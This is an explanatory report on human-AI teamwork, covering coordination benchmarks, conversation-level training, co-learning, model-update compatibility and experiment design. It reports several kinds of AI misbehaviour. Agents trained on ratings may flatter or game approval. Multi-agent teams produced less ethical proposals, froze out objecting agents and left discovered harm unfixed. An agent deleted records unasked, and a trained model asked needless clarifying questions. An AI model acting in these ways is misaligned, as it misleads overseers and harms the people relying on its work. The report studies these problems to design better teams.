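Scores between programs have risen even faster. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave coding agents two hours to write a program that would cooperate with unknown partners. The agents could test their programs only against copies. The finished programs ran without a language model, and the researchers paired programs from separate runs that had never met. These are the average scores on one layout of Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game, where partners have to form a convention while they play:

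| Source of the program | With its own copy | With a program from a separate run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 145 | −81 |
| Fictitious co-play | 35 | 6 |
| Written by GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 |
| Written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 |

Coding agents scored highest with separately produced partners on all six layouts. In one version of the card game Yokai, programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote averaged 6.9 points with such partners, while pairs of people averaged 5.7. Earlier in 2026, other researchers found that even simple coordination tasks defeated programs written by older language models, which had to write them in one go, without testing them.

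The choice of objective matters at least as much with more capable models. When Chirra and colleagues told the agents to maximise the score with a copy instead, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between their scores with copies and with strangers, because these models were also better at inventing private conventions.

A result from the card game Hanabi is more directly useful to an office. Players see everyone's cards except their own and exchange a limited number of hints. Many people follow written conventions about what the hints mean. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.9 points out of 25 with a bot that follows these conventions. When the researchers gave the model a written description of the conventions, the average rose to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. An older method scored 19.7 with bots trained on records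 of human games but only 5.2 with the convention bot, so an agent that plays well with one group can play badly with another. Priya's team can apply this by writing down what a blank cell or the word "done" means.

All the partners in these tests were programs, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence that the agents coordinate effectively with people. The coding agents may also understand each other partly because their models learned from similar text, which helps with people only to the extent that people share the same assumptions. Tests with live players still use the older, simpler kitchens. In one of them, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that programs generally scored lower with people than with other programs, and attributed this to differences in players' experience. It also counted collisions per delivery, which is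 useful because a team can score well while one member keeps having to step aside.

### From the next reply to the whole conversation

Developers usually train language models on preferences. People, or another model, compare possible replies to the same message, and a reward model learns to predict which reply they would prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to maximise

E[ r(h, a) ]

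where h is the conversation so far, a is the next reply, r is the predicted preference and E stands for the average over many conversations. In words, the aim is for people to like the next reply.

A team cares more about where the conversation ends up. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) writes this aim as choosing the model's adjustable numbers, θ, to maximise

J(θ) = E[ R(τ, z) ]

Here τ is the whole conversation, including the user's answers, and z is what the user wants or knows but has not told the model. R is a score for the result and can include a penalty for the user's time and effort. Conversations should on average end well for users whose wishes the model can learn only by talking to them.

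The two aims can lead to different replies. Suppose that blank arrival times are errors in 60% of files like the bus data. A report scores 1 if its headline is true and 0 if it is false, and asking Priya subtracts 0.1 for the time it takes.

| Agent's reply | Rating of the reply alone | Expected value at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the rows and sends a chart | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Asks what the blanks mean | 0.5 | 0.9 |

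Suppose a user asks an agent to chart data from a file with blank entries. The agent can delete the blanks and draw the chart, or first ask what they mean. Training that rewards only the next reply favours drawing the chart immediately, while training that rewards the result of the whole conversation favours asking. But if blanks were errors in 95% of such files, deleting them would be worth 0.95 and asking would still be worth 0.9, so the agent should draw the chart without asking. Training on outcomes can therefore teach an agent when to ask as well as to ask more often.

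The difficulty is that nobody knows where a conversation will end when the model is choosing a reply. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, estimate it by simulation:

1. The model writes several possible replies.
2. For each one, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns.
3. Software scores the continued conversations, and their average becomes the reward for that reply.
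4. Training makes the better-scoring replies more likely.

The score has three parts:

R = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + judge's rating

Task success might be the share of tests that the code passes. Length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, and its penalty is weighted by λ and capped at 1. The judge, another language model, rates how interactive the conversation was on a scale from 0 to 1.

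In one case, a user wanted code that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote code that also put everything in lower case and removed common words, which the user had not requested, and the final code was wrong. The trained model first asked what the user needed. A judge that assessed only the immediate reply rated the code above the question. Both replies scored zero for immediate task success, because the code was wrong and the trained model had not answered yet. Only the reward based on the whole conversation was clearly higher for the question.

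The researchers then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or the trained one. The trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original. It was also 15.6% faster than the assistant with instructions, which often asked unnecessary questions. Participants judged their own documents, so the study doesn't show that a reader would have found them better. The model was small (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters), and current models may respond better to a simple instruction.

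### Asking, waiting and adapting

Training a model to ask more clarifying questions can also make it ask more needless ones. Wu and colleagues trained a model this way on coding tasks, then tested it on questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it gave a direct answer to only 72% of the clear questions, compared with 90% for the original. If ten requests in a hundred were ambiguous, the trained model would ask about five useful questions and 25 needless ones, compared with about two and nine for the original. The extra questions are worthwhile before an agent deletes records, but people would soon tire of them in ordinary chat.

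Developers now train agents both to ask for missing information and to avoid unnecessary questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new language model, reports that some training tasks had a simulated user who held back information, so the agent had to ask for it. Other parts of the training penalized unnecessary follow-up questions and clarifying instead of answering. The penalties made both follow-up questions and clarifications rarer. Whether this is an improvement depends on which questions the agent stopped asking, which can't be determined from a count.

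Agents need a different training set-up to learn when to wait. In the conversations that Wu and colleagues simulate, the model replies to every message, so it can't learn when silence would be better. An agent in a shared channel would need the option to say nothing and a penalty for each interruption. The simulation would also need several people, because a message that helps one person may interrupt another.

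An agent can adapt to one person without being retrained each time. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) tested agents over repeated sessions with 100 simulated users who had different preferences. Agents solved fewer problems in conversation than on their own, and fewer still when the users had preferences, because users spent their turns correcting the agent's behaviour. The remedy was to train models to write a short note reflecting on each session and keep it for the next. A study with real users supported the findings. An advantage for the bus project is that Priya can read and correct the note. If it wrongly includes "Priya prefers incomplete records removed", she can delete that line before the agent acts on it.

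The choice of simulated user for training also affects how people rate the resulting assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), 283 people compared writing assistants side by side over at least five turns. They described the one trained with a learned simulator as more engaging and more aware of the context, and they tended to prefer it more often in later turns.

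### Feeling understood without scoring higher

People also adapt to each other by guessing what the other person believes, wants and plans to do. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. It becomes mutual when a person and an agent each make such guesses about the other.

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested what theory of mind adds to an agent that works with a person. A person and an agent built on GPT-4o mini each controlled a cook in a shared kitchen and made three kinds of burger as orders came in. Only one of the agent's two versions had a theory-of-mind module. Every 75 time steps, the language model in that version read the history of the game and wrote a short note about the person's habits and plans, which then guided the agent's tasks and messages. The researchers gave the model instructions instead of training it, so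 the experiment tests the effect of the ability but doesn't show how to train it.

They also tested four rules for who could send messages. Each participant played three games with each version of the agent, under one of these rules. After exclusions, 68 people remained. The table shows the average of their best scores.

| Who could send messages | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
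| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The module made no significant difference to the scores, which fell by an average of 0.2 points, weighted by group size. For comparison, the lowest-value burger earned 15 points. But people, who had not been told which version had the module, agreed more strongly with the statement "I feel the agent understands me" after playing with it (by about 0.34 standard deviations, p < 0.001).

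Participants commented that they felt understood when the agent took on tasks that complemented their own and did not repeat what they were doing. An agent can do this even when the overall plan is slow, which may explain why the score did not rise. The kitchen also allowed each cook to make burgers alone, which left less to gain from good coordination. The same module might have raised the score on a task that neither could finish without the other.

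The module may also have been weak to begin with. In a preliminary test with a rule-based partner, the agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. The researchers call this a significant improvement, but with only ten games per version and such variable scores, a gap this large would arise about one time in eight even if the module had no effect.

Messages did not help either. Scores were lowest when both sides could write and highest when neither could. Most people who could send messages averaged less than one per game, and they complained that writing distracted them from cooking. They judged the agent by its actions instead. The bus project moves more slowly, so writing a message distracts Priya less than it distracted the cooks.

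### Learning to win approval

An agent trained on people's ratings can raise them by doing better work or by making the same work more pleasing, and the ratings do not distinguish between the two. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* that a reply people prefer in the moment may increase over-reliance. Admitting uncertainty or asking a question may improve the work even though people like it less. As a mild example, training on whether people felt understood would have rewarded the theory-of-mind module, although it did not raise the team's score.

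Training on whole conversations doesn't remove the problem. Suppose Jonas rates the whole conversation on Friday and doesn't know about the cancelled buses. He gives 0.9 if the chart arrived on time and 0.8 if a question delayed it. Deleting the rows again earns the higher reward, because he can't see the error. A long conversation also gives the agent more ways to influence his rating. It could learn to consult him on trivial choices, such as the chart's colours, so that he feels involved.

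The reward in *CollabLLM* leaves some room for this because it adds the judge's rating to task success. If success, like the rating, is scored from 0 to 1, a lively conversation that fails at the task can earn as much as a dull one that succeeds. In the document task, the judge gave the trained assistant 92 out of 100, compared with 62 for the better untrained assistant, but similarity to the target text was only slightly higher, at 36.8 compared with 35.0. There is no sign that the trained assistant flattered people, and one participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". But the reward still creates an incentive to flatter, which a more capable model might learn to exploit.

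Ignoring approval altogether would be a mistake, as the example of the cook who wanted tomato soup shows. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, people also preferred the program with a human model to another that delivered about as many soups, so their preferences reflected something that the score didn't measure. It helps to separate what a rater can judge from what he can't. Jonas knows better than anyone whether he wanted a chart, whether the agent interrupted him too often and whether he understood its message, but he doesn't know what the blanks mean.

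Jonas's rating should therefore count for the first kind of question. The second kind should be settled by evidence that the agent can't influence by being likeable, such as tests of the code, old files with known answers, and the judgment of experts who see the finished report but not the conversation. When later events will show whether the agent was right, the rating can be collected afterward, because Jonas's opinion a week after the council meeting is worth more than his opinion on Friday.

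If developers multiply task success by the rating instead of adding the two, an agent that fails the task gets no reward, even if its rating is high. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a related design, in which penalties from two graders multiply the preference reward, so a flagged reply loses reward even if people like it.

Chen and colleagues suggest a stricter standard for the team as a whole, which amounts to synergy at each step of the work:

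r(both) > max( r(person alone), r(agent alone) )

A reward based on the margin would be zero for a pleasant conversation that didn't change the result. It would take a lot of work to use, because developers need to know how each side would have done alone. Chen and colleagues offer the margin as a definition, not as a tested training method.

None of the studies with people compared these designs, so developers also need a way to detect whether one fails. They can keep one measure out of the reward, such as how often people accept planted errors. If training raises satisfaction from 70% to 85% but acceptance of planted errors also rises from 30% to 45%, the agent has become more persuasive, and the higher satisfaction does not justify releasing it.

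## Training people and agents together

In co-training, the person and the agent both change through working together, and the changes last into later work. For example, Priya might learn to open every file in which the agent mentions "incomplete records", and the agent might save a note that she wants row counts first.

Training one side while the other stays fixed doesn't meet this definition, whether Priya practises with an unchanging agent or developers train an agent on recordings of people. Familiarity doesn't meet it either, since Priya may work faster after a year of daily use even if the agent hasn't changed. Both sides have to change as a result of their shared work. If Priya takes a course in March and the supplier releases a new model in April, both have changed, but neither has learned from the other.

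Researchers use several overlapping terms for how people and agents adapt and learn together. *Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) separates them by how long the change takes and whether it lasts. Co-adaptation takes seconds to hours and may disappear afterwards. Co-learning takes hours to weeks, has learning as an explicit goal and produces lasting changes, so it is closest to co-training. Co-evolution continues for weeks to years. The paper describes co-learning as a cycle in which partners first adapt to each other, often without noticing, and then talk about what they have started doing. Talking about it helps them keep good habits when the task changes, but a busy team can easily skip this step.

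### Why two learners are harder than one

Priya and the agent each have two ways of dealing with blank arrival times. The table shows how long one file takes.

| | Priya watches for questions | Priya cleans the blanks by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks about blanks | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Agent skips blanks without asking | 90 minutes | 60 minutes |

They lose time when their habits don't match, because the agent waits for an answer or Priya waits for a question. Suppose they start in the top right corner, with the agent asking while Priya cleans by hand. Both adjust to what the other did last time, so the agent stops asking and Priya starts watching for questions. The next file also takes 90 minutes. If both adjust again, they are back where they started. Either change alone would have worked.

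They can also get stuck in the bottom right corner. A file there takes 60 minutes, twice as long as necessary, but if either side changes alone, the next file takes 90. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing on its own. A pair can settle into a bad equilibrium as easily as a good one. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) reports three experiments in which people and machines adapted to each other and tended to reach an equilibrium rather than keep changing indefinitely.

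Keeping one side fixed prevents the chase, but the result depends on which side is fixed. Starting from the top right corner, the pair reaches 30 minutes if only Priya changes and 60 if only the agent does. At 60, they are stuck unless they agree to change together.

Trust and workload can make a team unstable too. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulated an hour of planning in which trust, shared awareness, workload and the AI's authority all affected one another. The simulated people and AI both gained knowledge for half an hour, then trust collapsed and the AI lost its authority. No real people took part and the researchers chose the equations, so the simulation shows that this failure is possible, but not how likely it is.

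### What researchers have tried

*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) is the broadest overview. They searched for work published before January 2024, found 373 records and kept about 80 (their totals vary between 77 and 82). Reinforcement learning was the most common method, with 21 studies, followed by Bayesian networks, which calculate probabilities from evidence, with four. The tasks included search and rescue, waiting tables in a simulated restaurant, carrying a table with a robot, playing Go, and controlling devices through muscle signals.

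Most of the studies were small. Fifteen had fewer than ten participants, and 23 listed none, some because they were purely conceptual. Kumar and colleagues classify 69 studies as two-way, meaning they concern people and machines adapting to each other, but don't count how many measured change on both sides. The closest figure is that only two of 77 studies used learning rates to measure performance.

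In an experiment by van Zoelen and colleagues, a person and a virtual robot could both learn as they worked to free an earthquake victim from a pile of rocks. The robot could lift and break large rocks, while the person could lift only small ones but was better at predicting which rocks would fall on the victim. The robot used reinforcement learning during the task, so its behaviour changed as the person's did. The results suggest that the robot learned better when people adapted more.

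The label "two-way" can be misleading, because Kumar and colleagues also apply it to a search-and-rescue experiment in which the robot did not learn.

### Learning design patterns

Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues (2022) reported that experiment in *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning*. A learning design pattern is a reusable plan for an exchange in which one teammate learns from another. It specifies when to use the exchange, what each side does and what could go wrong.

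Thirty-five people took part, and the researchers analysed data from 31. Each participant worked with a robot in a simulated village after an earthquake to find victims and bring them to a command post. Only the robot could clear debris, and only the person could treat the wounded. Partway through, a second earthquake struck. The participants knew that earlier inspections of nearby buildings were now out of date, but the robot continued without taking the second earthquake into account.

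After this first run, 16 people worked through two patterns:

1. **Situation report.** The person opened a report on the robot's puzzling action, showing its goal and the beliefs behind it, such as an outdated belief about a building.
2. **Knowledge rule.** The person completed a rule beginning "if an earthquake hits", and the robot showed step by step how the rule would change its behaviour. Thirteen of the 16 wrote a correct rule.

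The other 15 people went straight to the second run. Afterwards, all 16 people who had used the patterns gave a correct explanation of what the robot did after the earthquake, compared with six of the other 15. Nine of the 16 also commented that the robot had improved, compared with two of the 15, although it behaved the same way with both groups.

The patterns had no detectable effect on how smoothly people thought they worked with the robot, or on the team's performance. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues suggest this was because one piece of knowledge mattered too little to the whole rescue, and because the robot worked so independently that people seldom needed to intervene.

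The design also made it harder to detect an effect on performance. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot by following a script. In the second run the robot responded correctly to the earthquake for everyone, so the people who had taught it the rule had no advantage over those who hadn't. The experiment could test whether understanding the robot helped the team, but not whether teaching it did. It is good evidence that a short, structured exchange helps people understand a machine, but the robot did not learn from the exchange.

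A follow-up by van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025), *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, made the robot's improvement depend on the person. A program controlled the robot, which drove slowly through mud until the person taught it to go round. The robot also took shelter in a doorway when another earthquake was coming, and the person had to learn this from it. All 45 participants could learn from the robot's behaviour, but about half also exchanged explanations and direct requests with it and received prompts to reflect.

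In the group with the extra exchanges, 78% learned to tell when an earthquake was coming, compared with 36% of the others. The group with the extra exchanges was also caught in the open less often, but no other performance measure differed significantly. They reported more mental effort, 9.7 on a 20-point scale compared with 6.6. The developers had programmed in advance what the robot could learn and when, and the researchers studied only the people's learning.

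Priya could use both patterns. She would ask the agent which assumption led it to delete the rows, write "if an arrival time is blank, ask what it means", and have the agent describe what it will now do. The robot's forecast came from the rules that controlled it, but a language-model agent's forecast may not match what it does, so Priya would need to test it on a copy of the data, as she would the agent's explanations.

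### What exists for language-model agents

Researchers have tried parts of co-training with language-model agents. *MultiSessionCollab*, described earlier, trained agents to keep notes on their users, but mainly with simulated users. The five-week study of student teams followed real people, but the researchers rewrote the agents' instructions themselves. Neither study trained a person and an agent together and measured lasting change in both. Kumar and colleagues list only one entry under generative AI, a 2023 discussion of learning with such tools that had no participants. An employer therefore can't use these studies to decide whether co-training works better than training each side separately.

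Most workplace agents run on a model that isn't retrained while people use it. The material around the model, such as its instructions and saved notes, does change from day to day. The model itself usually changes when the supplier replaces it, so a team member may spend months learning how one model behaves and then suddenly have to work with a different one.

### When the supplier updates the model

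A better model can make a team worse. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measure the risk with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model got right

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one is right on 90, but the new one fails on eight of the 80 that the old one got right. That leaves 72 cases that both models get right, so compatibility is 72 ÷ 80, or 90%.

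Suppose Priya had learned exactly where the old model failed. She accepted its 80 right answers and corrected the other 20 herself, so she got all 100 right. If she works the same way after the update, she accepts the eight new errors and her total falls to 92. She also spends time checking the 20 cases she distrusts, although the new model gets 18 of them right. An update that scored 85 but kept all the old 80 would have left her total at 100.

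Bansal and colleagues tested this with online workers, who used advice from an AI called Marvin to judge whether objects were defective. Accepting a right answer from Marvin earned four cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could instead have the answer computed, which was always correct but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average, while someone who knew exactly when to accept would average 3.2 cents per object. Marvin's errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as failing on blue squares.

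Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the accuracy of Marvin, the AI system, to 85%. Teams did better than with no update if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but worse if it did, because people had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

Ordinary training doesn't prevent an updated model from making errors that the old one didn't. The researchers trained simple prediction models on 200 examples and then again on 5,000. The second versions were more accurate, but their compatibility, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also got right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At the lowest score, for predicting deaths in hospital, the new model failed on 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. These were small models from 2019, so the figures don't apply to current agents, but the same score can be used to evaluate them.

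Developers can reduce the problem by training the new model to minimise

L + λD

where L is the usual penalty for errors, D is an extra penalty for errors on cases the old model got right, and λ sets how much the extra penalty counts. In the tests, a moderate λ made updates more compatible at little cost in accuracy, while pushing compatibility higher cost more.

An office that buys its agent can't retrain the model, but it can calculate the compatibility score from its own old files. It should first compare two runs of the old model, since their answers may differ. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each case right, and its errors are random, two runs will have a compatibility score of about 90%, so the same score after an update would be no cause for alarm.

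The score also differs from person to person. If all eight new errors are in data cleaning, the update doesn't affect Jonas, who relies on the agent only for charts. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore adapts the extra penalty to each user's experience. In one test, the best version of this method improved the balance between accuracy and compatibility by about 4% for some groups of users and 60% for others.

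### Memory and personalisation

Saved notes can carry over some of what a team has learned when the model changes. The clearest test of this idea in the search-and-rescue research used a robot without a language model. Kim, van Zoelen and Neerincx (2026), in *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory*, collected 209 routines that people in earlier studies had described after working with the robot. Each routine paired a situation with the actions to take in it. Software grouped similar routines, and the researchers chose a typical one from the group with the highest success rate and loaded it into the robot before the robot met a new partner.

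With the routine, teams rescued the victim in 41.3% of rounds, compared with 25.7% without it. The advantage was greatest at the start, when partners know least about each other. But teams may have done better because the robot started with more information about moving rocks, not because teamwork improved. The routines in the chosen group consisted almost entirely of robot actions and depended little on what the person did.

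An agent's notes can likewise contain facts about the task or guesses about a person. "A blank arrival time can mean a cancelled bus" is useful to anyone who works on the data. "Priya approves deletions without comment" may describe one week in which she was too busy to read the messages. If the agent asks fewer questions because of that note, Priya has fewer chances to object, and her silence seems to confirm it. A pair could develop the 60-minute habit this way. Each note about a person should include its date and the event that prompted it, so that Priya can judge whether it still applies.

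Notes also need retesting after a model update, since "be careful with blanks" might lead one model to keep the incomplete rows and another to delete them.

### How people change over months

An agent that learns from people's ratings depends on their standards, which may change over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), Zhang, Wang and Chen had 63 researchers rate sets of AI-generated research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Both sets also included the same human-written idea. The two ratings of that idea agreed only moderately (0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be due to chance.

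Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. The new ideas seemed better, but the gain disappeared once the team corrected for the change in how people rated the repeated idea. The study shows that one round of ratings is an unreliable target for training. It doesn't show that working with AI shifts people's standards, because the researchers did not use an agent over those weeks.

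A team can easily check whether a rater's standards have changed by having the rater score old work again. Suppose Jonas gives the agent's charts an average of 6 in March and 7 in June. The agent may have improved, but if he also rates the same old chart 5 in March and 6 in June, he has probably become more generous. A single person's ratings vary a lot, so it's better to repeat several old charts.

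People can also lose skills they no longer practise. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The comparison was not randomised, so a change in workload or patients may explain part of the drop.

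People who rely on an AI assistant may never acquire the skill themselves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library, with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without it scored 67%. The experiment covered a single session, so it didn't measure learning over months.

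Skill loss matters more in co-training because the agent learns from Priya's corrections. If she forgets how cancelled buses appear in the records, she may teach it the wrong rule and no longer know enough to notice the mistake.

### Changing both sides safely

No trial has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step addresses a problem described above.

1. **Save the starting point.** Keep a copy of the agent's instructions and notes, and record the model version. Ask the supplier how long the old version will remain available.
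2. **Set aside fixed test cases.** Choose perhaps 100 old items with known answers and keep them out of the agent's memory. Priya would remember them, so she needs fresh items of similar difficulty each time.
3. **Change one side at a time.** Freeze the agent for two weeks while Priya practises. Then have her keep to the same way of checking while the agent's notes change. Run the tests after each stage.
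4. **Brief people again after an update.** Tell them what has changed in terms they can act on: "The new version finds more missing buses but sometimes counts replacement buses twice. Check those until further notice." Until they have had some practice, treat the agent as new on any task where compatibility fell.
5. **Test Priya alone.** Every few months, have her clean a short file without the agent.
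6. **Test each side with an unfamiliar partner.** Pair Priya with a different agent, and the trained agent with someone who has never used it.

For the last step, suppose Priya and the agent scored 60 together before training and 80 afterwards. Priya then scores 64 with another agent, up from 60 before the training. Amina scores 62 with the trained agent, up from 60 with the copy saved before training. Of the 20-point gain, about four points come from Priya's skills, about two come from the agent's, and the other 14 appear only when the two work together.

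Those 14 points are useful while the pair stays together, but the office would lose them if Priya went on leave or the supplier withdrew the model. She and the agent should therefore write down the habits that produced them, such as when the agent should ask a question. If Amina's score with the trained agent rises from 62 to 75 after she reads those notes, most of what the pair learned can be passed on.

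## Designing a test of a mixed team

Researchers can run a team of agents hundreds of times under identical conditions by fixing the model, the instructions and the tools. They give every run the same job and keep a full log. A test of a mixed team can borrow some of these methods, but people remember earlier runs, so they can't start each one afresh.

### What tests of all-agent teams have found

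*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with "AI organisations", which are teams of agents with different roles and a common goal. In each of the 12 tasks, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Ten tasks asked for a consulting proposal, for example on how a regional bank could raise its profits, and two asked for software. The researchers ran each consulting task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

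Teams built on Claude Opus 4.1 met the business goals better than a single agent built on the same model, but their work was less ethical. A language model graded the proposals, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of them without knowing which system wrote each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, these raters gave single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 and teams 0.38. Single agents refused more jobs, which earned them high ethics grades, but more than three-quarters of the gap in the grading model's scores remained when the researchers left out the refusals.

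Two patterns in the logs may explain this. Agents with a narrow part of the job, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole proposal. When other agents objected by email, their colleagues ignored them and later stopped writing to them. With Claude Opus 4.5, however, the gap nearly disappeared in the consulting tasks and one of the software tasks but stayed the same in the other software task. Two GPT models showed no general gap.

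*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from November 2026, tested newer models and possible remedies. It asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so a program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 of the 100 test patients. Since 28 of them had sepsis, it could catch at most half of the cases.

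In the basic team, a project manager divided the program among eight coders. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times. Teams built on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. For Opus 4.1, the gap was about five points. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. So neither how a model behaves alone nor how a team performed on another task is a good guide to how safely the team will work.

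Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent finished its own part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program or to fix harm they discovered. Adjusting for these behaviours reduced the average gap across the models from 24 points to four. This is only a correlation, and it was weaker in the news task. The tests of remedies are better evidence, because the researchers chose which teams got which remedy. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, allowed that coder to change any file, and gave every coder a written safety specification.

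*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The users shared something, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. In the budget task, the team built on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent. In the group orders and bookings, a user's special request was nearly always sent to the agent that completed the order or booking, but in roughly a third to a half of cases that agent acted before the message reached it.

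The researchers reran orders that had gone wrong, this time blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73.1% of these reruns honoured the request, but so did 45.5% of control reruns in which the researchers changed nothing. An office that introduces a new rule after a bad week will probably see some improvement whether or not the rule works, so it needs a comparison group that works without the rule.

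### Which findings carry over to mixed teams

Diffusion of responsibility probably carries over to mixed teams, since psychologists first studied it in human bystanders. Jonas may assume that Priya has compared the final chart with the records, while she assumes that he has. Dividing up the work creates a similar risk, whether people or agents do the parts. Amina can check her own depot's cancellations perfectly and never notice that another depot is missing. People also act before they have read their messages.

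Other findings depend on the team having no people in it. Agents could shut out an objecting agent by leaving it off their emails, but if they left Priya off, she could still walk over to Jonas's desk and raise her objection. In the shared-budget task, users stated their needs in an opening message and took no further part, so nobody could complain when an agent did nothing.

The remedies may not transfer to mixed teams either. In the clinic task, Paliskara and colleagues raised the success rate of teams built on Opus 5 from 70.5% to 95.3% by adding three instructions for every agent. People forget instructions, especially under a deadline. Software can make sure a message is in an agent's context before the agent acts, but a person can mark a message as read without reading it. None of the three studies included people on the teams, so the size of these effects in a mixed team is unknown.

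### Comparison arms

An arm of an experiment is a group that works under one set of conditions. A test of a mixed team needs four, shown here with invented scores:

| Arm | Score | What the comparison with the mixed team shows |
|---|---|---|
| People working as usual | 70 | Whether the whole change is an improvement |
| People with the same time and tools, but no agent | 76 | How much the agent adds |
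| Agent alone | 80 | How much the people add |
| Mixed team | 84 | – |

The second arm gets the same deadline, training time, checklist and data as the mixed team, but no agent. Here the mixed team scores 14 points more than people working as usual, but six of those points come from the extra time and the checklist, which the office could have without an agent. The team also beats the agent alone by four points, so it achieves synergy.

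All the arms with people should have the same number of people, unlike in several of the experiments described earlier. The agent-only arm should be the best agent-only setup the office could use, with instructions written for an agent working alone. If a one-page note about blank arrival times would let the agent do the job without Priya, the office should find that out before it assigns her to the team.

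The choice of tasks can determine a test's result in advance. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) had 45 student and graduate programmers each attempt two tasks alone and two with an agent. They solved 19% of the tasks alone and 31% with the agent, while the agent alone solved less than 1%. This is clear synergy, but the researchers had accepted a type of task only if the models they tried almost always failed at it. The experiment shows that people can add a lot where agents fail, but not how often agents fail in ordinary work. An office should draw its test tasks at random from its actual work.

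*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test on real software problems, with some teams in which the person and the agent work at the same time and others in which they take turns. The bus project's agent works overnight, so a test in which Priya works alongside it all day would miss the hand-offs where the trouble started.

### Assigning people to arms

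A computer should assign whole teams to arms at random. If it assigned individuals, Jonas might be in the arm without an agent but still see the charts an agent made for Priya. With few teams, chance could put most of the experts in one arm, so the researchers should first group the teams by experience and randomise within each group. Experience here means both knowing the subject and knowing how to work with AI. Kulveit and colleagues regard skill with AI as a particularly important source of misleading differences, so the researchers should give a short test of it before assigning the teams.

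People may refuse to work without an agent. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, began an experiment on software developers' productivity in August 2025 but later judged the data unreliable, mainly because many more developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. This probably made the measured speed-up too small, since the developers who gain most from AI had the most reason to decline. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part.

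An employer can reduce the problem by promising every team the agent once the test is over. It should also record how many people decline and how they normally use AI. The analysis should count each team in the arm the computer assigned it to, even if a team with an agent hardly uses it. Leaving those teams out would limit the agent arm to keen users, while the other arm would still include teams that would hardly have used an agent.

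### Errors, breakdowns and new partners

As in the training session described earlier, a colleague outside the team should plant errors in the files. Errors in the source records, such as a depot that appears twice, affect every arm equally, so they should be in the files used to compare scores. Errors planted in the agent's work measure how much people rely on it, but they would put the mixed team at a disadvantage against an agent working alone without them, so they should be in separate files that don't count towards the score.

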